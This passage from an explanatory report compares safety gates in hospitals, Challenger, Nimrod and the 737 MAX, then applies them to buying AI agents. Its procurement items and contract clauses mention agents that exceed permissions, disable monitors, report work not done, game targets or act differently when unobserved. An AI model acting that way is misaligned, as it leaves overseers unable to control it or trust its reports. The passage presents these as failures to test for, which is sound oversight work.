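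Many hospitals adopted the checklist after these results. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering about 216,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

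The checklist may still have prevented some deaths in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out a benefit close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals but not a smaller one. If the checklist caused the fall of 0.06 percentage points, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months. Ontario also had less room to improve. In the four richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

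The main dispute is whether Ontario's surgeons really used the checklist. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and the provincial figure never fell below 98% after June 2010. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, an article in The Hospitalist, draws on an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard. Urbach and colleagues themselves cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Patients with a complete checklist had 77% lower odds of dying than patients treated before its introduction, while those with a partial one did no better than the earlier patients. But a team trying to save a dying patient may well leave boxes blank, so some of that gap reflects how sick the patients were. Canadian doctors who had helped introduce the checklist objected to Urbach's methods and conclusions in a reply published by Longwoods, and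 worried that the study would do patients a disservice.

### Catheter infections and the power to stop a procedure

A central venous catheter is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein near the heart. If bacteria get in with it, the patient can die of a bloodstream infection. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) followed 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, that adopted five practices such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine. After 16 to 18 months, the mean infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a catheter).

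The units used a checklist, but the programme also trained a doctor and a nurse in each unit as leaders, put all the supplies on one cart, and gave staff regular figures on infections in their own unit. Colleagues were to stop anyone who broke the rules while inserting a catheter, except in an emergency.

The details of that last rule come from an earlier project at the Johns Hopkins Hospital, described in *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004). Nurses first watched doctors for two weeks without telling them why. The doctors followed every rule in 62% of 26 procedures. The unit's leaders then told the doctors about the checklist and gave nurses the power to stop a procedure. If a doctor refused to correct a mistake, the nurse was to page the senior physician. In the first month, nurses had to intervene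 in 12 of 38 procedures (32%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that doctors made mistakes nearly as often as before and that nurses now stepped in to correct them. Nurses also said they felt more comfortable intervening because the unit had made it an expected part of the job.

Infections in that unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in early 1998 to none in late 2002. The nurses' power to stop can't explain the whole improvement, because they received it only in December 2001, after the unit had introduced training, the cart and a daily question about whether each catheter could come out. The rate also fell, from 5.7 to 1.6, in a comparison unit that received only the training.

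The Michigan study had no control group, did not measure whether staff followed the practices, and had no baseline figures for 48 of its 103 units. Later research makes its result more believable. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, cite a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals assigned to the programme improved faster than the background trend.

England then tried to copy it with Matching Michigan, a programme that a government agency ran in more than 200 intensive care units between 2009 and 2011. Adult units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's figure. But the units had joined in four waves, so researchers could compare those in the programme with those still waiting, and the waiting units improved just as fast. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later account of national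 monitoring, puts the overall fall at 60% but adds that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours in 19 English units to find out why. Seventeen of the units took part in the programme. Staff in one said it had transformed their work, staff in five said it had helped existing efforts, and staff in the other 11 gave it little credit. Government policy had promoted the same practices since 2007, so many doctors thought they had already solved the problem. Only eight of the 17 units understood that someone should go through the checklist while the doctor inserted the catheter, not afterwards, and only two did so consistently. One senior nurse said hospital executives sent emails demanding the missing data, "so you go back to just tick boxing".

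A junior doctor in the same study described inserting catheters with only a pair of gloves because the senior doctor on duty insisted on it. In the transformed unit, by contrast, the lead doctor asked experienced nurses to watch insertions and interrupt, and made sure they watched the senior doctors too.

### Which explanation fits best?

Study design explains part of the difference between these results. The largest reductions come from studies that compared one period with another. Where researchers had a comparison group, as in England and at Johns Hopkins, that group improved too. The randomised trial is the main reason to think that something in the Michigan programme did work.

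Training explains less than it first appears to. Ontario hospitals did not have to provide formal team training, but 97 of the 101 ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. Perhaps a short course is not enough. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the research that found large benefits combined checklists with extensive team training or covered the patient's whole stay. Even successful training can leave habits largely unchanged. *The Impact of Bedside Behavior on Catheter-Related Bacteremia* (2004) reports that audits 18 months after a course that had reduced infections found only modest compliance with good practice.

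When everyone signs a checklist but little changes, poor compliance is probably the best explanation. That leaves open why staff in some places do what the list says. The authority to stop seems important. This fits the nurses at Johns Hopkins and the transformed English unit, and Relias Media's *'Zero' heroes are those that speak up for safety* quotes a Johns Hopkins physician who considered staff feeling able to speak up the strongest predictor of good care. None of these studies changed only the authority to stop, so its separate effect remains unknown. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* calls it a myth that a "simple checklist" explained Michigan's results, and the evidence supports that.

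Hospitals are also an easy case because nobody in an operating room gains from leaving a sponge inside a patient. The checklist mostly helps people do what they already want to do. But a company that refuses to release its own product may lose money and customers. Three accidents show how gates perform under that pressure.

### Challenger: proving that a launch was unsafe

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest previous flight, and the forecast was much colder than that.

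Thiokol could have refused, because a senior NASA official on the conference call said he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. But he also said the recommendation appalled him, and a colleague challenged the evidence because O-rings had been damaged on a warm flight too. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves to withdraw the objection, although the engineers who had raised it still opposed the launch.

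Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove that this one was unsafe, and they couldn't.

The data would in fact have supported them. In arguing about temperature, both sides concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. The Commission added the undamaged ones and found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

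C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.3%

Nobody did this calculation during the call. Under the normal burden of proof it would have been unnecessary, because Thiokol had no flight evidence that the joints would seal at the forecast temperature.

NASA had also weakened an earlier gate. In 1985 it placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and the booster project's manager then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials who gave the final approval for Challenger did not know about the constraint, the waivers or the previous evening's argument.

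### Nimrod: a safety case nobody read properly

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely reached a hot-air duct, and that the danger came from design changes made decades earlier.

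The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before the fire, that was meant to find such dangers. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote it for a Ministry of Defence project team, which could have rejected it. The independent adviser, a defence technology company called QinetiQ, could have withheld its support.

BAE knew the work was unfinished. It had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many there were. The project team failed to check the work properly, and QinetiQ indicated that it was satisfied without having read any of BAE's reports. According to Haddon-Cave, the safety case became a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying. He believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

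This failure is harder to detect than Challenger's, because nobody overruled an objection. Two organisations each had the power to refuse, but the existence of a document seems to have reassured them more than its contents should have. The long record of safe flights was also weak evidence. The duct and the fuel had been close together for years without a fire, which showed only that the necessary combination of leak and heat was rare.

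### Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that approved an outdated description

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse to certify the aircraft. But US law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. These representatives act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. They could withhold approval of a piece of work or report a problem to the FAA.

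According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several of the representatives knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

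Boeing also influenced what the gate covered. In internal notes from 2013, Boeing employees warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had promised one airline $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA staff who decided on pilot training agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual without knowing about the change.

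After the first crash, the FAA had a second chance to refuse. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Seven authority tests

The questions below are our own synthesis of the hospital studies and the three accidents. They help in judging whether a gate can stop a system, and they apply to an AI release as much as to an aircraft.

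1. Did someone fix the criteria before anyone knew the results? Thiokol's engineers proposed their temperature limit the night before launch, when accepting it meant a delay, and their managers dropped it within hours. A limit agreed months earlier would have been harder to argue away.

2. Does missing evidence count as a failure? The Nimrod's open hazards should have blocked acceptance, and so should the lack of flights as cold as the one planned for Challenger. In both cases the gate treated "we don't know" as permission.

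3. Can the person who decides impose a stop without answering for the release date? Thiokol's head of engineering could not ignore the wishes of his company's biggest customer for boosters. If the agency's head of purchasing has promised ministers that the agent will be working by April, somebody else should decide whether it passed.

4. Is the scope of the gate beyond the control of those it binds? Boeing could reduce the scrutiny of MCAS by describing it as part of an existing function. An AI vendor could do something similar by calling a new model a minor update. Red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, can expose such gaps in AI procurement checklists too, as the next section describes.

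5. Are waivers written, time-limited and visible to outsiders? NASA's waivers were on paper, but the people who gave final approval did not know about them. A waiver that someone can renew for every flight is also no longer an exception. (US agencies now have waivers for AI, which a later section covers.)

6. Does a pass lapse when the system changes? The FAA's decision on pilot training survived a change that made MCAS far more powerful. The Nimrod became dangerous through modifications to an aircraft that people already trusted.

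7. Can outsiders check the record, including refusals? Ontario's hospitals graded themselves, while in Michigan infection-control staff from outside the intensive care units counted the infections. Refusals matter because a gate that never refuses anything is suspicious. If one in ten releases deserved refusal and reviewers caught them all, the chance of 40 approvals in a row would be 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

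These tests should not be added up into a score, because a gate that passes six of them can still be useless if the person in charge loses their job for saying no. The tests also interact, so an independent decision-maker is little help if the company being judged controls what that person sees, which was roughly the FAA's position.

The nurses' checks at Johns Hopkins largely meet the conditions on the list. The rules existed before each procedure, the nurses could stop a doctor and were not responsible for how many patients the unit treated, and infection-control staff tracked the results. The weak point was the exception for emergencies, since a doctor in a hurry might call anything an emergency. But the nurses also recorded how many procedures were emergencies, so anyone reading the record could see that the exception was used for only three of 38 procedures in the first month.

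These tests are drawn from inquiries into disasters, which examine gates that failed, and some successful gates may have the same defects. Delegated certification, for example, does badly on the third test, yet commercial flying became far safer over decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. Those employees often know the aircraft better than the regulator does, and a fully independent inspector might miss faults that they would catch. A poor result on one of the seven tests is therefore a reason to examine a gate more closely, but doesn't prove that it is a formality. To learn how well the tests predict failure, researchers would have to apply them to a large set of gates before knowing which ones had let something dangerous through.

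### What gates cost

The case against gates begins with time. While a useful system waits for approval, nobody benefits from it, and some good systems fail their tests by bad luck. Suppose that a proposed system is bad with probability *q*, and that releasing a bad system causes harm *H*. The gate stops a bad system with probability *s*. It delays every system by *d* months and wrongly refuses a good one with probability *f*, which costs a further *r* months. If a good system is worth *B* a month, the gate is worth having when

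*q* · *s* · *H* > (1 − *q*) · *B* · (*d* + *f* · *r*)

The 3,000-run test in the previous section caught the worse agent 95% of the time and rejected the better one 26% of the time. Suppose one agent in ten is bad, the test takes a month, wrongly rejecting a good agent delays it by three more months, and a good agent saves the agency €100,000 a month. The gate then costs an average of about €160,000 per agent tested, through delays to good agents, and pays for itself only if a bad release would do more than about €1.7 million of harm. That much harm seems likely from a benefits agent that could wrongly refuse thousands of people, but not from a tool that suggests meeting times.

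If reviewers approve everything, *s* is zero, so the gate prevents no harm but can still take as much time as a real one. It may even cause harm if a signed safety case discourages people from looking for problems, as apparently happened with the Nimrod.

Harm from delay also tends to be less visible than harm from approval. A regulator that approves a dangerous drug will hear about its victims, but people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it exists. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a stricter 1962 US drug law had more than halved the flow of new drugs without noticeably improving their average quality. Critics replied that the decline began before the law and also occurred in other countries. The size of the effect is still disputed, but Peltzman was right to count the drugs that never reached patients as a harm.

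Some gates are quick. The eight hospitals took between a week and a month to introduce the surgical checklist, and nurses at Johns Hopkins completed theirs in about three minutes. Gates become more of a burden when they require documents that nobody uses. Staff in several English intensive care units saw Matching Michigan mainly as an order to collect data, and they resented spending time on a problem they thought they had already dealt with.

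The objection that gates reward paperwork over judgement is more serious, because Challenger partly supports it. Thiokol's engineers had a well-founded fear about cold joints but could not quantify it, and NASA's demand for proof helped to defeat them. If a gate accepts only measurements, an experienced person's sense that something is wrong will not count. To avoid this, a team that wants to go ahead should have to produce the evidence the checklist requires, while a reviewer should need only a reasoned suspicion to pause the process for a few days and investigate.

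That remedy has a drawback too, since cautious reviewers could pause everything. An organisation can limit this by giving each pause an end date and requiring the reviewer to explain what would resolve the concern. It can also save the slowest checks for decisions that are hard to undo. A shop that can disconnect its refund agent in a minute can rely on a quick test and a small trial. The slower checks make sense for a company about to publish a model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy, because it has no way to recall the weights afterwards.

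The hardest quantity to estimate in the calculation is *q*, the chance that the system is bad. Before Challenger, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000, while some engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The engineers' estimate would have justified a long delay, whereas almost no gate would have been worth even a day's delay if the managers were right. An AI company faces the same temptation to choose a low number when it calculates whether its own gate is worthwhile, so someone who does not gain from the release should estimate *q*.

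## What can a buyer demand before it signs, accepts or pays?

Unlike most outside evaluators, a buyer can withhold its money. It needs no new law to do this, and it doesn't have to prove that a system is dangerous. But this power shrinks as the purchase goes on. Before the benefits agency signs, it can choose another bidder. A year after launch, its caseworkers may have moved to other jobs, and the agency may tolerate a failure that it would have rejected during bidding.

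### The stages of a purchase

A public purchase usually begins with a tender, which invites bids and states what the product must do. Any condition that should exclude a product belongs in the tender, because the agency has spent little and the bidders are still competing. Purchasing law also tends to stop the agency from adding major conditions later, since losing bidders could complain that the rules had changed. If the agency forgets a condition, it may have to wait for the next contract to add it.

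Even with a good tender, an agency can choose a less safe bid if high scores for price and features make up for a low safety score. Suppose price and features are each worth 40 points and safety 20. A cheap agent that scores 40, 35 and 5 gets 80 points and beats a safer one that scores 28, 33 and 18, for a total of 79. The agency should therefore make its safety requirements pass-or-fail and score only the bids that meet them.

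The agency can also test the finalists before it chooses one. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, already requires US federal agencies to test proposed systems as far as practicable. The 3,000-run test described earlier rejects a good agent by chance 26% of the time, so an agency that tests only the winner, after signing, may have to start again. If it tests three equally good finalists before signing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.26³, or less than 2%.

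Testing more candidates also makes it more likely that a bad agent passes. If three agents each fail an average of once per 1,000 claims, at least one would pass the test about 14% of the time. The agency should test the winner again at acceptance, with fresh claims.

A vendor's claims, such as those in a sales demonstration, may not be binding unless the contract repeats them. The contract also has to give the agency the rights it needs for its tests, such as the right to read the logs and to plant violations without warning.

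Acceptance is when the buyer confirms that the delivered system meets the contract. Refusing the system at this point wastes months of work, but the agency still has most of its money and its old way of handling claims. Software contracts often make acceptance automatic if the buyer doesn't object within, say, 30 days, so an agency whose testers are busy could accept a system that nobody has tested. The agency should strike out that clause and require a signed acceptance.

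Holding back enough of the payment gives the vendor a reason to repair what fails. But if the agency holds back 10% of a €2 million contract and a faulty monitor would cost €300,000 to repair, the vendor saves money by giving up the €200,000. The agency would do better to pay for each claim processed, starting only after the agent has passed.

Renewal gives the agency a second chance to refuse, which is fairly easy if it starts looking at alternatives a year ahead. Termination is the hardest way to refuse. If the agent saves ten minutes on each of 100,000 claims a month, it replaces about 16,700 hours of work a month, or roughly 110 full-time caseworkers. An agency that has let those people go can't realistically use its right to terminate, because it no longer has the staff to do that work.

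### Where each item belongs

The previous sections derived six items for the benefits agent. The agency should place each one at the earliest stage where its test can produce useful evidence.

| Item | Stage for refusal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within its authorised scope | Scoring, when finalists process 3,000 claims in the agency's test system | The access log reveals violations automatically, so testing several bidders is cheap |
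| Staff can stop the agent and reverse its actions | Tender for the design; acceptance for the drill | A vendor can't easily redesign the stop control later, and the drill needs the agency's own systems |
| The agent's work is open to monitoring | Acceptance | The monitor has to be connected to the agency's logs before testers can plant violations |
| The agent behaves alike when it believes it is unobserved | Acceptance | The test needs a close copy of the live system |
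| The agent does not game its targets | Final payment, after a small pilot | Reviewers need claims that the agent has closed |
| The agency tests the agent again after a change | Contract, then every update and renewal | A vendor has little reason to grant this right after signing |

The item on gaming targets is harder to test safely because it needs real claims and could hurt people. During the pilot, a caseworker should confirm every claim closure before it takes effect. The agency then learns how the agent responds to the target without anyone losing money as a result.

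### Wording for the contract

The clauses below are illustrations, which a lawyer would have to fit to local purchasing law. The evidence clause belongs in the tender.

> Each finalist gives the agency a working copy of its agent for 20 working days, in an environment the agency controls. The agency tests the agent on claims the finalist has not seen, and keeps the logs. The agency rejects any bid that does not include this access.

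The re-testing clause supports the agency's refusal to connect an unapproved version.

> The supplier gives 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions or monitor. The approved version stays available until the agency approves the new one in writing. An urgent security fix may go live immediately, but if the new version has not passed the tests within ten working days, the agency disconnects the agent.

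The ten-day limit stops an emergency exception from becoming permanent, as the waivers for the shuttle's O-rings did. The promise to keep the approved version available can be hard to honour if the vendor rents its model from another company, which may retire the model halfway through a three-year contract. The agency should ask for the model's retirement date before it signs.

An incident clause should also cover other customers, since a failure in another city may be the best warning the agency gets.

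> The supplier notifies the named official within 24 hours of learning that the agent, or another customer's agent with the same model or tools, acted outside its permissions, disabled a monitor or reported work it had not done. The supplier does not wait until it knows the cause. The agency may suspend the agent without penalty while it investigates.

The vendor may say that it owes other customers confidentiality. It can leave out their names and still describe the failure.

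The exit clause has to deal with the data and the work as well as the fee.

> The agency may end the contract without a fee if the agent fails a required test and the supplier does not correct the failure within 30 days, or if the supplier withholds required evidence. The supplier hands over all case records, logs and instructions in an open format within ten working days. It supports the agency's return to manual work for 60 days and then deletes its copies of the data.

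Once a year, one office could process claims for a week without the agent. This would show whether the agency could stop using it, and would keep some caseworkers in practice.

### How a vendor can comply with the text and defeat its purpose

A well-worded question doesn't help much if nobody on the buyer's side can judge the answer. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) examines two lists already in use: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and AI Procurement in a Box, guidelines that the World Economic Forum published in 2020 for governments to adapt. The researchers talked to officials who had seen these lists used in the Canadian, Brazilian and Singaporean governments. They also asked a Harvard machine-learning laboratory to red-team the Forum's guidelines by looking for ways to comply with the text while subverting its intention.

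Most of the laboratory's attacks relied on reading a requirement narrowly. To escape a demand for transparency, for instance, a vendor could claim that its algorithm for scoring cancer severity was too complex to explain. A purchasing officer might believe this, but an expert would know that in many medical and criminal-justice applications, developers can train an equally accurate model that is simple enough for anyone to inspect. The buyer could close this loophole by requiring the vendor to build such a model and report the accuracy of both before it can claim that its algorithm is too complex to explain.

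Another attack used accurate but incomplete statistics. A vendor selling a system that decides who gets a vaccine first could report the age, gender, race and insurance status of the patients in its training data. The officer would check that the local population fell within those ranges, without thinking to ask how many of the patients had weak immune systems or worked on the front line.

The Canadian requirement that departments test data for "unintended data biases" has a similar weakness. Suppose an algorithm that predicts reoffending is wrong for 20% of black people and 20% of white people. If most of its errors label black people as high risk and white people as low risk, it discriminates despite the equal error rates. An algorithm can also accurately predict the wrong thing. If predicted healthcare use is treated as a measure of illness, people who have had trouble getting to a doctor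 will seem healthier than they are and get less help.

Zick and colleagues conclude that a checklist helps an expert remember what to check but doesn't replace the expert, just as a flight checklist doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane. They found only a few gaps in the lists themselves. The Forum's guidelines, for example, include "end-to-end auditability with a process log", which is sensible if someone knows what the log should contain.

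Some of the governments had expert units that could help, but officials said it was hard to get other agencies to consult them. These units had time to seek out buyers and offer advice because they dealt with only a few purchases a year, and they would not have that time if AI purchases became common. A small agency that can afford an expert for only a few days should hire one to design the tests and again to interpret the results, since a generalist can handle most of the work in between.

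Zick and colleagues red-teamed only the Forum's guidelines, and they do not state how many officials they interviewed. Their attacks show what a determined vendor could do, but nobody counted how often real vendors try such attacks.

### Purchases that never reach the checklist

The officials also described systems that avoided scrutiny altogether. Many governments apply their full purchasing rules only above a certain contract value, and a pilot can easily cost less. For a parking study, one city had a vendor film a central square in a historically over-policed neighbourhood and analyse the recordings with AI. The study fell below the threshold because it covered only one square, though a camera's price has little to do with its effect on the people it films.

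AI can also be part of another product. One government bought a case-management system to help caseworkers evaluate welfare claims. The software used AI to decide the order in which caseworkers saw the claims, which could affect the outcomes. Nobody had expected AI when the purchase began, so the AI rules never applied.

A checklist applied at purchase does not cover systems that agencies build themselves. A government attorney told the researchers that this was a significant obstacle in Brazil, where the government builds most of its AI products itself. Elsewhere, agencies did not know the checklist existed, or could not tell whether their system was risky enough to need it. One official said that whether a system was risky enough was the question the office heard most often.

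Zick and colleagues would close these gaps by requiring some checklist process for every AI system, even if it only confirms that the risk is low. That could create too much paperwork for a small office. A short screening question about whether the system ranks, scores, records or recommends anything about a person would catch most of the cases above. For products that contain no AI when bought, the contract can forbid the vendor from switching on an AI feature without written approval.

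They also found that governments published little that would help outsiders find problems. Even experts miss problems, especially when a system works well for most people but fails for a small group, and outsiders could find some of these failures. A public register of algorithms is not enough if it omits the training data, performance and monitoring results. Agencies also had a lot of freedom in how they complied, and often reported their own risk level.

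### Canada's four levels

Canada's rules deal with several of these problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal departments build as well as those they buy, which closes the in-house loophole. It sets no minimum contract value. It also covers tools that only assist a decision, so it could have covered the software that ordered welfare claims. It exempts systems in test environments.

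Before a system goes into use, the responsible senior official must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments should fill it in at the start of the design phase and again before use, and publish the second version. They must be ready to provide documents supporting their answers on request.

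The score places the system in one of four levels. The table combines the current score ranges with the conditions in the 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | None |
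| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Where the directive requires a review, the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. It may instead describe the system in a peer-reviewed journal. At the higher levels, it must also publish a description of the system. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and senior-level accountability, so a vendor should check the approvals against the version in force.

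The score has no pass mark. A very high score leads to more conditions and a more senior decision-maker, who can refuse approval. It is therefore important that a system is assigned to the right level, and two of the scoring rules make that less certain.

The tool lowers a project's risk score if the department earns enough points for mitigation. A project with 98 of the 169 risk points scores 58%, which is Level III. If the department also earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the tool reduces the score by 15%, to 49%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 conditions, the system would then need neither the deputy head's approval nor a human to make the final decision. The discount makes sense if the mitigation works, but the department scores its own mitigation.

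The other is that departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit, but for questions about risk it means that not knowing the answer lowers the risk score. Questions about the algorithm and its data carry up to 70 of the 169 risk points, and a vendor often knows those answers better than the department. A buyer can correct this by asking the questions in its tender and treating a blank as the riskiest answer.

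The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave a low rating, Level I with 30 risk points, to a system that helps manage a claims workload. Under the rules at the time, that level required no expert review and no notice to claimants. But anyone can read the published assessment and dispute the level, which was impossible for the welfare software in the study by Zick and colleagues. Projects that a department abandons at the design stage may leave no such record, since only the final assessment has to be public.

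When a department uses a vendor's proprietary software, the directive also requires the government to keep the right to test it, or have outsiders test it, for an audit, investigation or court case. Buyers elsewhere could demand the same right. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a significant change to a system requires a new assessment. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also record complaints and cases where a person overrode the system. The benefits agency should want both records, because a sudden rise in overrides could be its first sign that the agent has changed.

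### What US federal buyers must ask for

OMB's memorandum applies to contracts that follow from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, and to renewal options that agencies have exercised since then. An agency with an older contract therefore gets its chance to add terms at renewal. (A separate memorandum governs the AI that agencies already use, and the next section describes what happened when its deadline came.)

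The contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly. In its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which the vendor should not be able to see and which should resemble real use as closely as possible. The vendor must allow the access and time this requires. If the agency lets the vendor do the testing, it must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. Vendors may not use non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. For high-impact uses, they must also supply the information the agency needs for its impact assessment.

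OMB does not require several terms that the benefits agency would consider essential. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. It says agencies "should consider" asking for notice of new AI features. The list of contract terms doesn't include a duty to report incidents, so an agency that wants one must add it.

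The memorandum also leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text, but it still covers products that people use mainly for their AI. It might not catch a product that changes gradually after purchase. An office suite could be exempt when it is bought and two years later gain an agent that reads case files.

OMB tells buyers to avoid "unnecessary or overly-limiting requirements" and to describe the results they want. This approach suits the benefits agency's items, which specify what the logs must show and leave the design to the vendor. The agency should make an exception for the stop control and require a design that works without the AI agent's cooperation, because good results in a drill can't show that a future agent will cooperate.

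A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", also requires the large language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. OMB issued its memorandum on these "unbiased AI principles" that December. Vendors must provide at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, user guidance, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The order directed OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data. A vendor can instead show its neutrality through documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question.

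Neutrality has the same defect as "the agent must be honest", because people who disagree about politics will disagree about whether a model has passed. Unless an agency sets the questions and grading method beforehand, officials could use the condition to punish a vendor whose answers they dislike. The limit on technical disclosure does less harm to a buyer, since none of the six benefits items requires the model's weights. The order's most useful idea for other buyers is that the vendor pays to decommission the model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not correct the problem in reasonable time. A buyer could apply the same rule to an agent that opens the wrong files.

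### A small buyer and a dominant vendor

A federal government can insist on such terms because vendors want its business. A county with 20 caseworkers may get a standard contract and a choice between signing and going without. The vendor's refusal can be rational. Suppose that preparing a test environment and evidence costs it €400,000 once, plus €10,000 for each buyer, and that each county brings in €50,000 of profit. Agreeing to one county's demand loses €360,000. With *N* counties that make the same demand, the vendor gains by agreeing when

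*N* × (€50,000 − €10,000) > €400,000

so it takes 11 counties to change its answer. The demand has to be the same, though. If each county wrote its own test, the vendor might have to pay most of the €400,000 again every time.

This is the main case for shared templates, even where each county signs its own contract. The GovAI Coalition, which the City of San José started in 2023, has brought together hundreds of US public agencies, many of them local, and publishes templates for them. Vendors fill in the AI FactSheet to describe how their systems work, including their data and performance. The vendor agreement provides standard contract terms, and other templates cover an agency's AI policy and incident response.

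A county could attach the FactSheet to its tender and reject any bid that leaves it incomplete. The county would still have to add pass marks, because the right ones vary by product and the form is meant to fit every product. A shared template saves a small buyer the work of writing the questions, but it doesn't remove the need for an expert, which Zick and colleagues identified.

Agencies can do more by pooling their purchases under one contract. Eleven counties could share an expert, a test system and a set of 3,000 realistic claims, and a vendor that failed would lose all eleven customers at once. But if the joint test missed a problem, it would miss it for every county, so each should still run a small test on its own claims. The claims in the joint test must stay secret and change from year to year, or vendors will tune their agents to them.

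OMB's memorandum also provides for a shared repository, which may hold standard clauses and negotiated prices, but only federal executive agencies can use it. Opening the clauses to states and counties would cost little and would also help vendors, who could prepare one set of evidence for all these buyers. There may be good reasons to keep the negotiated prices private.

Pooling helps less with evidence that only the model's developer holds. The company that sells the benefits agent may have built it on another firm's model and may know no more than the agency about how that model was trained. A contract can require the seller to pass on the developer's safety documents and any outside evaluation of the exact model version used, but it can't bind a developer that hasn't signed it. A large group of buyers could refuse every product whose developer won't provide this evidence, though that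 threat works only if some other developer will provide it.

The buyer can detect some changes on its own. Suppose caseworkers normally correct 2% of the agent's drafts, and the agency has 500 random drafts carefully reviewed each week. It would expect about ten corrections. If it investigates whenever there are 20 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 0.3% of weeks, and it will catch a rise to 5% in about 87% of the weeks in which the higher rate persists. An alarm wouldn't show whether the cause was an unannounced model update or a change in the claims themselves, but either would be a reason to test again. Rare, deliberate misconduct would not show up in 500 drafts.

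A small buyer that can't get the evidence can still limit what the system is allowed to do. The county can deny the agent access to other claimants' files and the power to send letters, and let it only summarise documents that a caseworker has opened. The county usually controls those permissions itself, so it doesn't need the vendor's agreement. It gives up some of the savings, but it can grant more access later if the evidence arrives.

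## What happened when US agencies had to meet a checklist or stop using AI?

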